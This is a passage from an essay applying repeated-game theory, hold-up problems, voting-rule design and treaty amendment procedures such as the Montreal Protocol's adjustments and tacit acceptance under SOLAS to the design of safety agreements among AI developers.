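Farrell and Maskin give general conditions for two patient players to sustain a pair of payoffs. There must be a way to punish each player so that the cheater gets less than under cooperation, even with its best response, and the punisher gets at least as much. In the example, A can get at most 1 while B breaches, and B gets 6. (As Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on “Renegotiation in repeated games*, discovered, one step in the original proof was wrong, and the corrected conditions are slightly more demanding. The calculations above don't depend on that step.)

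Some games lack such a convenient punishment. When two firms compete on price, a cheater can slightly undercut any price the punisher sets, so the punisher struggles to make money while the cheater makes none. Farrell and Maskin calculate that such firms can share the full monopoly profit only if each gets at least about 32 percent of it. In a variant of the game stone, scissors, paper, renegotiation rules out cooperation altogether. But *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Evans and Maskin, 1989) shows that almost all two-player games with a finite number of actions have at least one efficient equilibrium that is weakly renegotiation-proof, provided the players are patient enough. For two parties, renegotiation is therefore more likely to rule out very unequal agreements than to make cooperation impossible.

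A punishment that hurts both sides may also survive if proposing to cancel it is risky. In the model in *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, one player may get a chance at the end of each period to propose a new plan. The players can share an understanding that whoever proposes to cancel a punishment will suffer for it and whoever rejects the proposal will benefit, so nobody proposes it. This is logically consistent, but it's hard to imagine two governments passing up an obvious improvement because of such an understanding.

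Penance has a serious drawback for safety rules, because B's reward for catching an untested release is permission to make one of its own. A payment would be safer. If both developers comply and A pays B 4, A still ends up with 0 for the quarter, and B has even less reason to forgive A. Each developer could deposit the money in advance so that a cheater could not refuse to pay.

### When many parties have to punish

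When B alone punishes A for cheating, B profits from A's penance, but when many parties have to punish a cheater together, they may lose more than they gain. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) studies *N* identical countries that each choose whether to cooperate, for instance by cutting pollution. If *z* countries cooperate, each of them gets *dz* − *c*, where *c* is the cost of cooperating, and each of the others gets *bz*. A country that has cheated must do penance by cooperating while the others defect.

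During the penance, each punisher gets *b* from the one country that cooperates. If the punishers forgive the cheater and everyone cooperates, each gets *dN* − *c*. They prefer to punish only if *b* is at least *dN* − *c*, or

*N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*

Suppose *b* and *d* are 3 and *c* is 4. With two countries, full cooperation gives each of them 2, while a country punishing a cheater gets 3, so the threat to punish is credible. With three countries, full cooperation gives each of them 5, but the two punishers would still get 3 each. They would rather forgive the cheater, so full cooperation breaks down.

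If *b* and *d* are 1 and *c* is 149, the limit is 150 countries. Under full cooperation, each of them contributes 149 and gets back 150, a net gain of only 1. Barrett concludes that a very large group can sustain full cooperation only when the total gains are small, so international agreements are weakest where the world needs them most. His result depends on countries being able to renegotiate and forgive a cheater. If they could not, the threat of ending cooperation permanently would sustain it among any number of countries, as long as they were patient enough.

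Legal obligation doesn't solve the problem, because a state can refuse to join. Barrett also considers a version in which states keep every treaty they sign. In that version, with five countries and the payoffs from the first example, two sign and cooperate, and three stay out. The signatories get 2 each and the outsiders get 6 each.

Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol is consistent with this, even though almost every country has joined it, because the gains from cooperation were small. Protecting the ozone layer was worth so much, he argues, that every industrial country would have banned ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country did. The treaty was needed to bring in poorer countries and to stop production from moving to countries outside it.

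Barrett says little about partial cooperation. He assumes that all countries are alike and that no one can exclude a cheater from the benefits of cooperation. The second assumption holds for a lower risk of catastrophe, but not for shared security research or incident reports. Five of the companies in the White House Accord could withhold these from the sixth if it cheated, without relaxing their own safeguards, so they would have less reason to forgive it than Barrett's countries have to forgive a cheater.

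### Why a party may regret investing in safety

Suppose A could spend 5 on an automated testing system that would make the rule 2 a year cheaper to follow for three years. If the rule stays the same, A saves 6, for a net gain of 1. But if the rule lapses after the first year, A and B have to negotiate a new one from scratch, and B can demand concessions because A now complies cheaply. If B captures half of the remaining savings, A saves only 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 and would have done better not to invest. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

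Harstad mentions that in 2008, some governments seeking concessions in climate talks argued that countries like Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy.

In one model of climate agreements, identical countries choose how much to emit and how much to invest in green technology. They can make binding agreements about emissions but not about investment, which is harder to verify. If an agreement lasts only a short time, the countries negotiate their emissions after they have invested. They agree on limits that allow every country to use the same amount of energy, so a country that has built more wind farms gets a lower emission limit.

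Countries that expect to negotiate emission limits invest less in preparing for lower emissions than they would with no prospect of an agreement, because an agreement will reduce climate damage anyway. The lost investment can outweigh the benefit of the limits, and short-term agreements then leave every country worse off than no agreement would. This is more likely when there are many countries, when investment is expensive and when the technology lasts a long time. Countries can't easily avoid this problem by promising not to negotiate, because an agreement benefits them all once they have invested.

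Longer agreements reduce the problem. If the limits are fixed for many periods, the countries invest efficiently until the last period, when the approaching talks discourage investment again. Harstad finds that a short agreement should be stricter than a long one, and that a long one should become stricter towards its end, because tight limits give the countries another reason to invest.

### Keeping the old rule during the talks

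The parties can also update a rule without letting it lapse. Suppose A and B always split equally whatever they gain over the default. If the default is no rule, the testing system is worth nothing to A unless they agree, so B gets half of its value. But if the old rule stays in force during the talks, the system saves A 2 a year with or without a new agreement, so B can't claim any of that saving and A keeps the full 6.

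A stricter default strengthens the incentive further. Suppose the system would save A 3 a year under the old rule but only 2 under the more relaxed rule that both developers now prefer. Investing raises A's payoff under the default by 3 a year, but lowers A's share of the gains from relaxing the rule by 0.5, because the two developers together now gain 1 less from the change. Investing therefore leaves A 2.5 a year better off, which is more than the 2 it actually saves under the relaxed rule. B has to give up more to get the strict rule relaxed because it is less prepared for that rule than A.

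In the model in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010), countries use this effect deliberately. They agree on limits stricter than they expect to want, invest, and then renegotiate the limits before they have to meet them. If the initial limits are set correctly, both investment and emissions reach the levels best for the countries as a group. An observer who saw governments repeatedly make ambitious promises and then relax them could easily mistake this for weakness.

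The result depends on the strong assumptions that countries are identical, that investment costs rise in proportion to the amount invested, and that renegotiation always produces an efficient agreement. The model also assumes that nobody breaks a limit in force, so it leaves out the problem that penance is supposed to solve. A strict default also works only if no party can leave it on its own. A company that can drop a commitment by itself, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, doesn't need to negotiate a looser one.

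It is unclear how serious hold-up is for AI developers. The companies in the White House Accord all made the same promises, so B can't easily demand stricter tests from A alone. But B could still block a stricter common rule that would make A's investment worthwhile. Some developers may even invest more because they expect new rules and hope their own methods will become the standard.

### Hold-up as a reason to join

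Fear of hold-up can sometimes lead more countries to take part. In a standard climate model, each unit of emissions a country cuts is worth 1 to every other country, and cutting *x* units has a net cost of *x*²/2 to the country itself. The members of an agreement choose the cuts that are best for them jointly, so each cuts one unit for every other member.

With four members, each cuts 3 units and gets 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. If one leaves, the other three cut only 2 units each, but the country that left gets 6 without cutting anything. With three members, each gets 2 whether it stays or leaves. So no agreement with more than three members is stable.

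In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, which Harstad wrote with Marco Battaglini, the members also invest in technology and choose how long their agreement lasts. If one country stays out, the others may sign only a short agreement in the hope that it will join the next one. Hold-up then reduces their investment, which also hurts the country that stayed out. This makes staying out less attractive, so the group can be much larger than three. But the threat of a short agreement isn't credible if hold-up does too much harm, because the remaining members would prefer a long agreement without the missing country.

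### The cost of a rule that can't change

The parties could try to avoid both problems by making a rule hard to revise. Harstad calculates what countries lose if they have to fix their emission limits before they know how serious the problem will be. In a simple case, each country's expected loss is *cσ*²/2, where *σ*² is the variance of the unknown change in greenhouse gases and *c* is how quickly the damage from an extra unit grows. Doubling the typical change quadruples the loss. The best agreement is therefore shorter when uncertainty is greater, and longer when hold-up does more harm.

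There is a case for revising AI rules more often than climate rules. Countries update their pledges under the Paris climate agreement every five years, while Anthropic revised its safety framework eight times in less than three years.

Suppose A and B's testing rule has a 10 percent chance each quarter of becoming outdated, after which complying is worth only 2 per quarter to each of them instead of 4. With a δ of 0.9, the rule is worth 40 to each developer if they can update it at once, but about 30.5 if they can never change it, a loss of about 24 percent.

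An outdated rule is also harder to enforce. If the payoff from mutual compliance drops to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threat of permanent breach deters cheating only if δ is at least 4/5, twice the original threshold. A single quarter of penance never deters it, because a cheater gains 4 at once and loses only 2 later. A developer that worries that revising a rule will weaken it should also consider how keeping an outdated rule weakens enforcement.

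A and B can reduce the conflict by separating what the rule will require from what a party owes for breaking it. They could drop an outdated test starting next quarter and still make A pay for skipping it last quarter. B would have little reason to waive a payment it was about to receive. A will probably say it skipped the test because the test was outdated. That claim is more believable if A asked for a revision before the breach.

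## When does majority voting lock in a worse rule?

When only A and B share a rule, each can refuse a revision that would hurt it. Larger groups often let a majority decide, so that one member can't block a revision. But a majority can choose a rule that is worse for the group as a whole, and then keep it.

Suppose five developers follow an old rule that pays each of them 4, and two new rules are available.

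| | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Old rule** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| **Rule one** | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 27 |
| **Rule two** | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 25 |

All five prefer rule one to the old rule. If they vote between the two new rules, though, A, B and C choose rule two. Compared with rule one, the three of them gain 4 but D and E lose 6, leaving both D and E with less than they had under the old rule.

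Whenever D and E propose a return to rule one, A, B and C will vote it down. Better arguments won't help, because the three haven't made a mistake. They would change their votes only if their payoffs changed, for instance if D and E paid them to switch.

The totals are meaningful only if we can compare payoffs between developers, which is often hard. Even without such comparisons, rule two violates the guarantee that no revision will leave a member worse off than under the current rule.

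The majority can choose the worse rule because each developer has one vote, however much it has at stake. If all five had equal stakes, the larger side would also have more to gain in total. Here A and B each gain 1 from rule two, while D and E each lose 3.

The majority may be unstable. If another draft rule gave A and B 3 each, C 8, and D and E 6 each, then C, D and E would vote for it, and A and B would look for a rule that wins C back. If the developers can divide the gains in any way they like, some majority will always prefer a different division, so they may keep revising the rule endlessly instead of locking one in. Lock-in is more likely when there are only a few complete drafts to choose from, which seems closer to how companies and governments usually negotiate safety rules.

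### Voters who don't know whether they will gain

A majority can also block a rule that would benefit a majority. Suppose stricter tests would raise A's and B's payoffs by 5 each. One of the other three would gain 4 and the remaining two would lose 3 each, but nobody knows which of the three has the models that suit the new tests.

The five developers would gain 8 in total. But C, D and E each have a one-in-three chance of gaining 4 and a two-in-three chance of losing 3, which is an expected loss of 2/3. They vote no, and the tests fail by three votes to two. If the tests were already in force, A, B and whichever of the other three had gained would vote to keep them.

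Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, developed this argument to explain why governments so often fail to adopt efficient policies. In their example, 40 percent of people work in an industry that is certain to gain from a reform. The other 60 percent work in an industry that will shrink. A third of them will move and gain too, but nobody knows in advance which ones. Each person who gains gets 0.2, and everyone else loses 0.2. The reform would therefore make 60 percent of people better off. But each person in the shrinking industry expects to lose about 0.067, so 60 percent vote no, even if they are rational and not risk-averse.

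Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that most voters will regret. Suppose A is sure to gain 5, while one of the other four will gain 10 and three will lose 3 each. Each of the four expects to gain 0.25, so all five vote yes. Once the rule is in force, the three losers know who they are and can repeal it.

The bias towards the old rule arises because voters find out who loses from a reform only if they adopt it. If most of them then regret the change, they can reverse it. After a rejection, C, D and E have the same reason to vote no next year.

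The possibility of repeal can turn voters against a reform. A developer might have to buy new testing equipment before it could benefit from stricter tests. If it expects a later vote to cancel the tests, it may oppose them even though it would gain if they were permanent.

Fernandez and Rodrik point to trade reforms in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey. Authoritarian governments opened these economies against the wishes of business, which later became the strongest defender of the new policies. This fits the model but isn't a clean test of it, partly because firms that the reforms ruined could no longer oppose them.

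A and B could promise to compensate the losers in full, which would cost 6 of their combined gain of 10. But once the tests were in force, A, B and whichever other developer gained would have enough votes to cancel the payments. Fernandez and Rodrik warn that promised transfers may fail for this reason. A and B could avoid the problem by paying C, D and E 0.7 each before the vote, which would just cover their expected loss and put the money in their hands before the payments could be cancelled.

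Finding out who gains would also help. If everyone knew that C's models suited the tests, C would vote yes and the tests would pass by three votes to two, but D and E would then be certain to lose.

Antonio Ciccone argues in his 2004 comment on the original article, also called *Resistance to Reform*, that the bias may be weaker than it looks. A reform gives people a reason to move into activities that benefit from it, and those who move will vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it had they known their prospects at the start. A developer that had hired staff and built equipment for the stricter tests might likewise vote to keep them.

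### What happens in the laboratory

In *Social Preferences and Voting on Reform*, Paetzel, Sausgruber and Traub (2014) tested the argument with groups of five people who voted with real money at stake. Everyone started with 240 points. In the condition most like the example above, two people would certainly gain 126 points from a reform. Of the other three, one would gain 126 and two would lose 69, so each of the three had an expected loss of 4 points.

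Each group voted twice. If the reform passed the first time, the participants learned who had gained and could repeal it in the second vote. They received only the payoffs from the second vote.

The groups passed many more reforms than self-interest would predict, and as groups they showed no bias towards the status quo. In a separate task, the experimenters had measured how much each person was willing to pay for a larger total or for a more equal split. People who valued a larger total often supported reforms that were likely to cost them money. Some who stood to gain voted no because the reform would increase inequality. Random mistakes explained part of the result.

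People in this experiment sometimes voted for the good of the group, but doing so cost them little. At the exchange rate of 4 euros for 100 points, the expected loss was 16 cents, or less than 2 percent of what each person started with. C, D and E in the example expect to lose about 17 percent of their payoff under the old rule. The participants were also less generous when they thought their own vote would decide the outcome, as each developer in a group of five may well think.

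In *Uncertainty and Resistance to Reform in Laboratory Participation Games*, Cason and Mui found instead that uncertainty about who would gain made reform less common, as Fernandez and Rodrik predicted. People in their experiment had to pay to take part in the political contest over a reform, so each was tempted to leave the effort to others on the same side. Together, the experiments suggest that the mechanism is real but that concern for the group can outweigh it when the stakes are small.

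### Losing control of the next decision

Members may know exactly what they would gain from a reform and still reject it because of the later rule changes it would make possible. Suppose A and B founded the group and are the only members with a vote. The rule they chose gives each of the five developers 4. If they gave the others a vote, C, D and E would join a system of shared monitoring, and everyone would get 6. But C, D and E could then outvote the founders and adopt a rule that gave themselves 7 each and the founders 3 each. A and B foresee this and keep control, so all five continue to get 4.

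Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, develop a general theory of situations in which a decision today affects who will have the power to decide tomorrow. They conclude that people often resist an efficient change because of the further changes it would bring.

Thinking ahead makes the problem worse. Suppose C, D and E would need one quarter to pass their own rule. A founder who shared the vote would get 6 for one quarter and 3 in every quarter after that. This is better than a steady 4 only if the founder's discount factor is below 2/3, so a patient founder would refuse the reform.

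Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude that an arrangement can survive because the alternatives that powerful members would prefer are themselves unstable. A and B would willingly share the vote if the payoff of 6 would last. One possible remedy is to require four votes out of five for any later change. C, D and E could not then pass their rule without a founder's support, so A and B would have no reason to keep the others out. In this case, a stricter voting requirement makes reform easier.

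The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face this problem. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might gain if more companies followed the same standards, but they might hesitate to admit companies that could later outvote them. The founders' reluctance would not necessarily serve the public, since newcomers might use their votes to improve the standards.

### When today's choice becomes tomorrow's default

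Under a continuing status quo, the last decision stays in force until the members replace it. Most laws and treaties work this way. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) shows that this can make parties vote differently even when they agree on what is best today.

Suppose A and B must both agree to any change. A lax rule is in force, but new evidence of danger means a strict rule would make each of them better off by 1 this quarter. Next quarter, they are equally likely to agree again about which rule is better or to disagree. If they disagree, A will gain 3 from the strict rule and B will lose 3.

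If they adopt the strict rule now and disagree next quarter, A will refuse to relax it. B would therefore gain 1 this quarter but expects to lose 1.5 next quarter, so it votes against the strict rule even though both developers currently prefer it. If the strict rule were already in force and both would gain 1 by relaxing it, A would refuse for the same reason.

Each party's fear strengthens the other's. If A sees that B opposes strict rules even when they would help both, A will expect any relaxation to last longer and will be more reluctant to agree to one. B will reason the same way about A. Dziuda and Loeper find that two parties with almost identical preferences can become completely deadlocked if they are patient enough.

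In the basic model, lock-in comes from requiring both parties to agree to any change, not from majority voting. A majority vote could even solve the problem. Suppose a third developer, C, joins, and its preferences always lie between those of A and B. C can safely vote for the strict rule today, because if it wants to relax the rule next quarter, it needs only B's support. The problem returns if the group requires more than a simple majority, because the votes that adopt a rule may then not be enough to remove it.

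B would also accept the strict rule if it lapsed at the end of the quarter. But letting rules lapse would bring back the hold-up problem and discourage investment in safety.

### One member's veto

Requiring everyone's consent would protect D and E from rule two. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock accepted in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that only unanimity ensures that no voter loses from a change. But agreement takes time and effort, and each extra vote a group requires makes it harder to reach.

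*The Calculus of Consent* proposes choosing the number of votes that minimises the sum of the harm members expect from decisions they oppose and the time and effort needed to reach a decision. Suppose that requiring four votes instead of three reduces the expected harm to a member by 1 and adds delay worth 0.3 on the same scale. Requiring a fifth vote reduces the harm by another 0.3 but adds delay worth 1. Four votes would then be best. The method is sensible, but the developers would have to estimate both quantities before they knew what they would be voting on.

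Much of the harm from requiring unanimity comes from members who hold out for a better deal. If rule one needs all five votes, E can refuse to vote for it, even though E would gain 1 from it. The other four would gain 6 in total, so if they can pay E, E can demand almost all of that. If D does the same, the two demands may add up to more than the others are willing to pay, and everyone stays at 4. A company that can't ask for money might ask for a later deadline or an exemption for its own models.

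Salvatore Nunnari studied a related danger in *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2021). In his model, a committee repeatedly divides a fixed sum, each division stays in force until the committee agrees on another, and one member has a veto. That member eventually gets nearly everything. Nunnari's laboratory experiments broadly support the model's main predictions.

A veto is especially damaging once a joint policy exists. Fritz Scharpf called this the joint-decision trap in a 1988 article about German federalism and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. When governments have no joint policy, those that want one have a reason to compromise, because failure to agree leaves them without it. Once they have a policy, failure to agree leaves it in force, so any government that benefits from it can refuse to change it. Scharpf used this to explain why the Community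 struggled to reform its expensive farm policy. Changing the voting rule also required every government's agreement, so any government could block the removal of the veto.

### Three, four or five votes

The five developers could compromise by requiring a supermajority, such as four of five votes. The table assumes that they start from the old rule and can choose either new rule, and that nobody holds out for a better deal.

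| Votes required | Rule adopted | Members needed to block a change | Winners who must switch sides to replace rule two with rule one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three (simple majority)** | Rule two | Three | One of A, B and C |
| **Four (supermajority)** | Rule one | Two | Two of A, B and C |
| **Five (unanimity)** | Rule one | One | All of A, B and C |

If a rule needs four votes to pass, A, B and C can't pass rule two on their own. Rule one still passes, because all five prefer it to the old rule. One holdout can no longer demand a payment, although two acting together still can.

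But the last column shows that a high requirement protects whatever rule is already in force. If the developers adopt rule two by simple majority and only then require four votes for changes, D and E will find it harder to undo the rule. D and E should ask for the higher requirement before the first vote, and be suspicious if A, B and C offer it afterwards.

A higher voting requirement also makes the problem of uncertain gains worse. In the example modeled on Fernandez and Rodrik, the stricter tests won only two votes, so they would fail under all three procedures. If everyone learned that C would gain, the tests would win a third vote, which is enough for a simple majority but not for any higher requirement.

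### Voting rules that survive a vote

Developers can also vote on how many votes to require. Barberà and Jackson (2004), in *Choosing How to Choose*, call a voting rule self-stable if a vote held under that rule would not replace it. For example, if a group needs three votes to change anything, that requirement is self-stable when no other number has the support of three members.

In the model, each member knows how likely it is to favour a typical change, but not what the next proposal will be. It cares equally about winning every vote, whether it supports or opposes the change. Under these conditions, a simple majority gives the group the largest total gain on average.

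If all members are equally likely to favour change, they will all prefer a simple majority to a higher requirement, even if they are very cautious. Suppose each of the five developers favours only one proposal in a hundred. When they disagree, a developer is more likely to be on the larger side than the smaller, so it wants the larger side to win.

When members differ, there may be no self-stable voting rule. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, three of five voters each favour half of all changes, the fourth favours 3/8 of them, and the fifth favours 3/16. The first three want to require two votes for a change, the fourth wants three, and the fifth wants four.

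If the group requires three votes, the first three members can lower the requirement to two. Two votes are then enough to change it again, so the fourth and fifth members raise it back to three. A requirement of four doesn't last either, because four members want to lower it. Nobody wants to keep a requirement of one or five.

A group can avoid locking in a worse rule by setting a separate requirement for changes to the voting rule. California shows what can happen if that requirement is too low. Until 2000, certain school taxes and bonds there needed two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority could change that threshold. That year, 53.4 percent of voters lowered it to 55 percent.

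In the model, simple majority voting on ordinary questions is always self-stable when changing the voting rule requires unanimity. Whatever the membership, at least one member will oppose raising the threshold and at least one will oppose lowering it. A two-thirds requirement for changing the voting rule is less reliable. In a group of 16, suppose 11 members favour nearly every change and 5 favour almost none. The 11 would like fewer than a majority of votes to be enough to pass a change, and they have the two-thirds needed to adopt that rule.

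A stable voting rule isn't necessarily a good one, and Barberà and Jackson say they don't aim to show which voting rules are better. Requiring unanimity to change the voting rule would also preserve many other voting requirements, good or bad. If the five developers began with a simple majority and required unanimity to change it, D and E could lose the vote on rule two and never obtain a higher requirement, because any of the winners could block the change.

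Their model also assumes that members care equally about every decision, which D and E clearly don't. The case for a simple majority is therefore strongest for routine questions, such as the format of incident reports, where each developer can expect to win some votes and lose others of similar importance.

### Whether the losers obey

In the cases so far, the losing side has to accept the result, but most international organisations can't force a government to obey a vote. In *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2006) ask when governments will obey anyway.

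Suppose a joint slowdown in AI development works only if all five developers take part, and benefits each of them by 4. In any quarter, slowing down also sets a developer back by 2, or by 6 if it is about to release an important product, so a joint slowdown leaves it with a net gain of 2 or a net loss of 2. The two outcomes are equally likely and independent across developers.

If an outsider could enforce the vote, the best rule would be to slow down whenever at least three developers were in favour. Without an enforcer, a developer on the losing side can save 2 by carrying on. It will obey only if it would lose more than that when cooperation ended. Under majority voting, future cooperation is worth an average of 0.375 a quarter to each developer. If one act of disobedience would end cooperation for good, obeying is worthwhile when the discount factor is at least about 0.84.

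Requiring four votes makes this worse. A developer on the losing side still saves 2 by disobeying, but the group agrees to slow down less often, so cooperation is worth only 0.25 a quarter. The developer will obey only if its discount factor is at least about 0.89. Under unanimity, no developer has to act against its own interest, so even an impatient one will obey. But all five rarely agree, and unanimity is worth only a sixth as much as majority voting.

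This illustrates Maggi and Morelli's general result. If members are patient enough, they should use the voting rule that would be best if someone could enforce decisions, which is usually some kind of majority. Otherwise they should use unanimity. In their model, raising the requirement only partway to unanimity doesn't help enforcement, although it may protect a minority like D and E from a bad rule.

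Majority voting should work better in organisations that make decisions often and whose members expect to stay in power, since both can raise the discount factor. It should also work better when members usually want the same thing, because they would lose more if cooperation ended and so have more reason to obey. If all five developers were in the same situation in half of the quarters, the required discount factor would fall from 0.84 to about 0.74.

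Some decisions matter so much that no government would accept losing the vote. With a discount factor of 0.9, future cooperation under majority voting is worth about 3.4 to a developer today, so it would obey a vote that left it worse off by 2, but not a rare one that left it worse off by 4. Maggi and Morelli conclude that an organisation may do best to decide technical questions by majority and sensitive ones by unanimity. The European Union does roughly this, requiring unanimity for foreign policy and the admission of new members. An AI agreement could similarly let a majority update a technical test but require every member's consent for a limit on computing power.

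Paying the losing side can make it more likely to obey, but the winners may refuse to pay, and members may vote against a proposal they support in the hope of being paid.

Punishment would probably work less well in practice than in the model because, as Maggi and Morelli acknowledge, members facing a permanent end to cooperation would want to renegotiate.

The model also assumes that members have equal votes and equal prospects, which is hard to defend for an agreement that includes the United States and China. A later paper, *Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (2020), studies a similar organisation and finds that the best voting rule can give members unequal weights. Under some assumptions, these weights resemble the distribution of voting power in the United Nations. Powerful governments might accept majority decisions more readily if votes were unequal, but smaller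 countries would have less protection against those decisions.

A majority also needs the minority to obey, which limits how badly it can treat them. Under rule two, D and E get 2 each. If either could leave and bring back the old rule, it would get 4, so A, B and C could not keep rule two in force for long without an enforcer or some other way to make D and E each lose more than the 2 they would gain by leaving. A mistreated company can probably leave a voluntary agreement such as the White House Accord, but a developer that dislikes the EU AI Act can escape it only by giving up its European business. Majority voting is therefore more likely to lock in a worse rule when the rule is binding, unless companies that left a voluntary agreement would lose important customers or access to chips.

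## Which revision procedures have worked in other treaties and standards bodies?

Some treaties let a majority change the rules for everyone, though an outvoted government can often leave the agreement. The best known is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Shipping treaties count a government's silence as consent. By contrast, the UN climate conference and the World Trade Organization (WTO) rarely change anything without consensus.

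### The Montreal Protocol

The parties to the Protocol can tighten controls on a substance it already covers by making an adjustment. Expert panels assess the science, technology and costs at least every four years. UNEP's *Article 2* then sets out these steps:

1. The secretariat sends the proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
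3. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can adopt the adjustment, provided they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.
4. The adjustment binds every party and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

Suppose 100 developing and 50 developed countries vote on an adjustment. If all 100 developing countries and only 25 developed ones support it, it fails despite having 125 of the 150 votes. Either group can block a change, but no country can do so alone.

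Originally, the two-thirds majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which favoured the largest consumers. The amendment agreed in London in 1990 replaced this test with the two majorities, as UNEP records. At the time, the parties were trying to get China and India to join.

Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The table lists the main changes. CFCs were common in refrigerators and aerosols, HCFCs and HFCs replaced them, and halons were used to put out fires. The phase-out dates are for developed countries unless otherwise noted.

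| Meeting | Adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| **London, 1990** | End CFCs by 2000 instead of halving them | Adds more CFCs and two solvents; in force 1992 |
| **Copenhagen, 1992** | End CFCs by 1996 and halons by 1994 | Adds HCFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide; in force 1994 |
| **Vienna, 1995** | Lower the HCFC limit; end methyl bromide by 2010 | None |
| **Montreal, 1997** | End methyl bromide by 2005 | Requires trade licences; in force 1999 |
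| **Beijing, 1999** | Minor changes to production allowances | Adds one substance and limits HCFC production; in force 2002 |
| **Montreal, 2007** | End HCFCs in developing countries by 2030 instead of 2040 | None |
| **Kigali, 2016** | None | Adds HFCs; in force 2019 |

Under the Montreal Protocol, adjustments take effect much sooner than amendments. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the London adjustments were dated 29 June 1990 and were in force by 7 March 1991. The London amendment took more than two years to enter into force, and then applied only to countries that had ratified it.

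Some adjustments were so small that they would hardly have justified a new round of ratification. The limit on a country's HCFC use includes a percentage of the CFCs it used in 1989, and in 1995 the parties cut that percentage from 3.1 to 2.8 (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*). For a country that had used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and no HCFCs, the limit fell from 3,100 tonnes to 2,800, with tonnes weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer.

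The Kigali amendment extended the Montreal Protocol to climate policy, since HFCs warm the planet but don't destroy ozone. Developed countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85 percent by 2036, and most developing countries by 80 percent by 2045. The amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect, but the United States had no duty to make the cuts until it ratified in 2022. Countries that have accepted the HFC controls can now tighten them by adjustment, so they need the slower amendment procedure only once for each group of chemicals.

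The original treaty also favoured stricter rules by default. Its 50 percent cut in CFCs would apply unless two-thirds of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so a government that wanted to stop the cut had to build a large coalition.

The United Nations (2018) reported that the ozone layer was healing and would probably recover by around the middle of the century. The adjustment procedure was only part of the reason. Chemical companies found substitutes, a fund paid many of the developing countries' costs, and, as Barrett argued, the industrial countries had good reason to act anyway. The parties seem to have agreed all their adjustments by consensus. The threat of a vote may have made opponents more willing to compromise, but the evidence for this is weak because the parties apparently never held one.

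### When silence means consent

Amendments to the 1960 treaty on safety at sea, known as SOLAS, needed formal acceptance from two-thirds of the governments that were party to it. IMO's *Conventions*, a guide by the UN's shipping agency, reports that none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 received enough acceptances.

An amendment can fail even if few parties object. Suppose a treaty has 150 parties and an amendment needs 100 acceptances. If 90 parties accept it, 10 oppose it and 50 never reply, the amendment fails.

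The same amendment would pass under tacit acceptance, which the 1974 version of SOLAS uses for most technical rules. A committee adopts the text and sends it to all parties. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or a shorter period of at least one year if the committee chooses, unless more than a third of the parties object. Parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage can also block it by objecting. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

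The IMO still needs formal acceptances to change its own founding treaty. One amendment adopted in 1991 took effect in 2008, and another, adopted in 2021, needed 117 acceptances and had 11 by January 2025, according to PortNews (2025). These amendments mostly concern how the organisation works, so governments may have felt less urgency about them than about safety rules. But SOLAS covered much the same subject before and after 1974, so comparing the two periods shows the effect of the new procedure fairly clearly.

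When changes take effect unless governments object, a government can become bound by something it never seriously examined. Several shipping treaties reduce this problem by exempting governments that object. For example, i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces a clause under which a change takes effect after 15 months unless a third of the parties reject it within 12 months. Parties that reject the change are not bound by it even if it takes effect.

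### A change too costly for tacit acceptance

In April 2025, the IMO approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set a fuel standard for ships and charge them for emissions above a limit. Supporters planned to adopt it that October by tacit acceptance, so that it could take effect 16 months later. Riviera's *International community falls short of adopting landmark rules to cut shipping emissions* reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance instead.

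The choice between tacit and explicit acceptance could have decided whether the rules ever applied. The shipping association BIMCO explained in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the framework's fixed dates were set on the assumption of tacit acceptance. With explicit acceptance, some of those dates might have passed before the framework was in force.

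The committee never voted on the procedure, because Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn the meeting for a year passed by 57 votes to 49. WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports that the United States had threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported a global fee. Tacit acceptance makes it easy for governments to stay silent once a text has been adopted, but it can't protect those that are afraid to vote for adopting it.

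By spring 2026, 59 countries backed the framework as a basis for further work and 51 wanted to reopen it, according to Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84*. The 59 supporters were a majority, but adopting the framework would have required two-thirds of the treaty parties voting. If all 110 countries had been entitled to vote and had voted in line with these positions, the supporters would have needed 74 votes.

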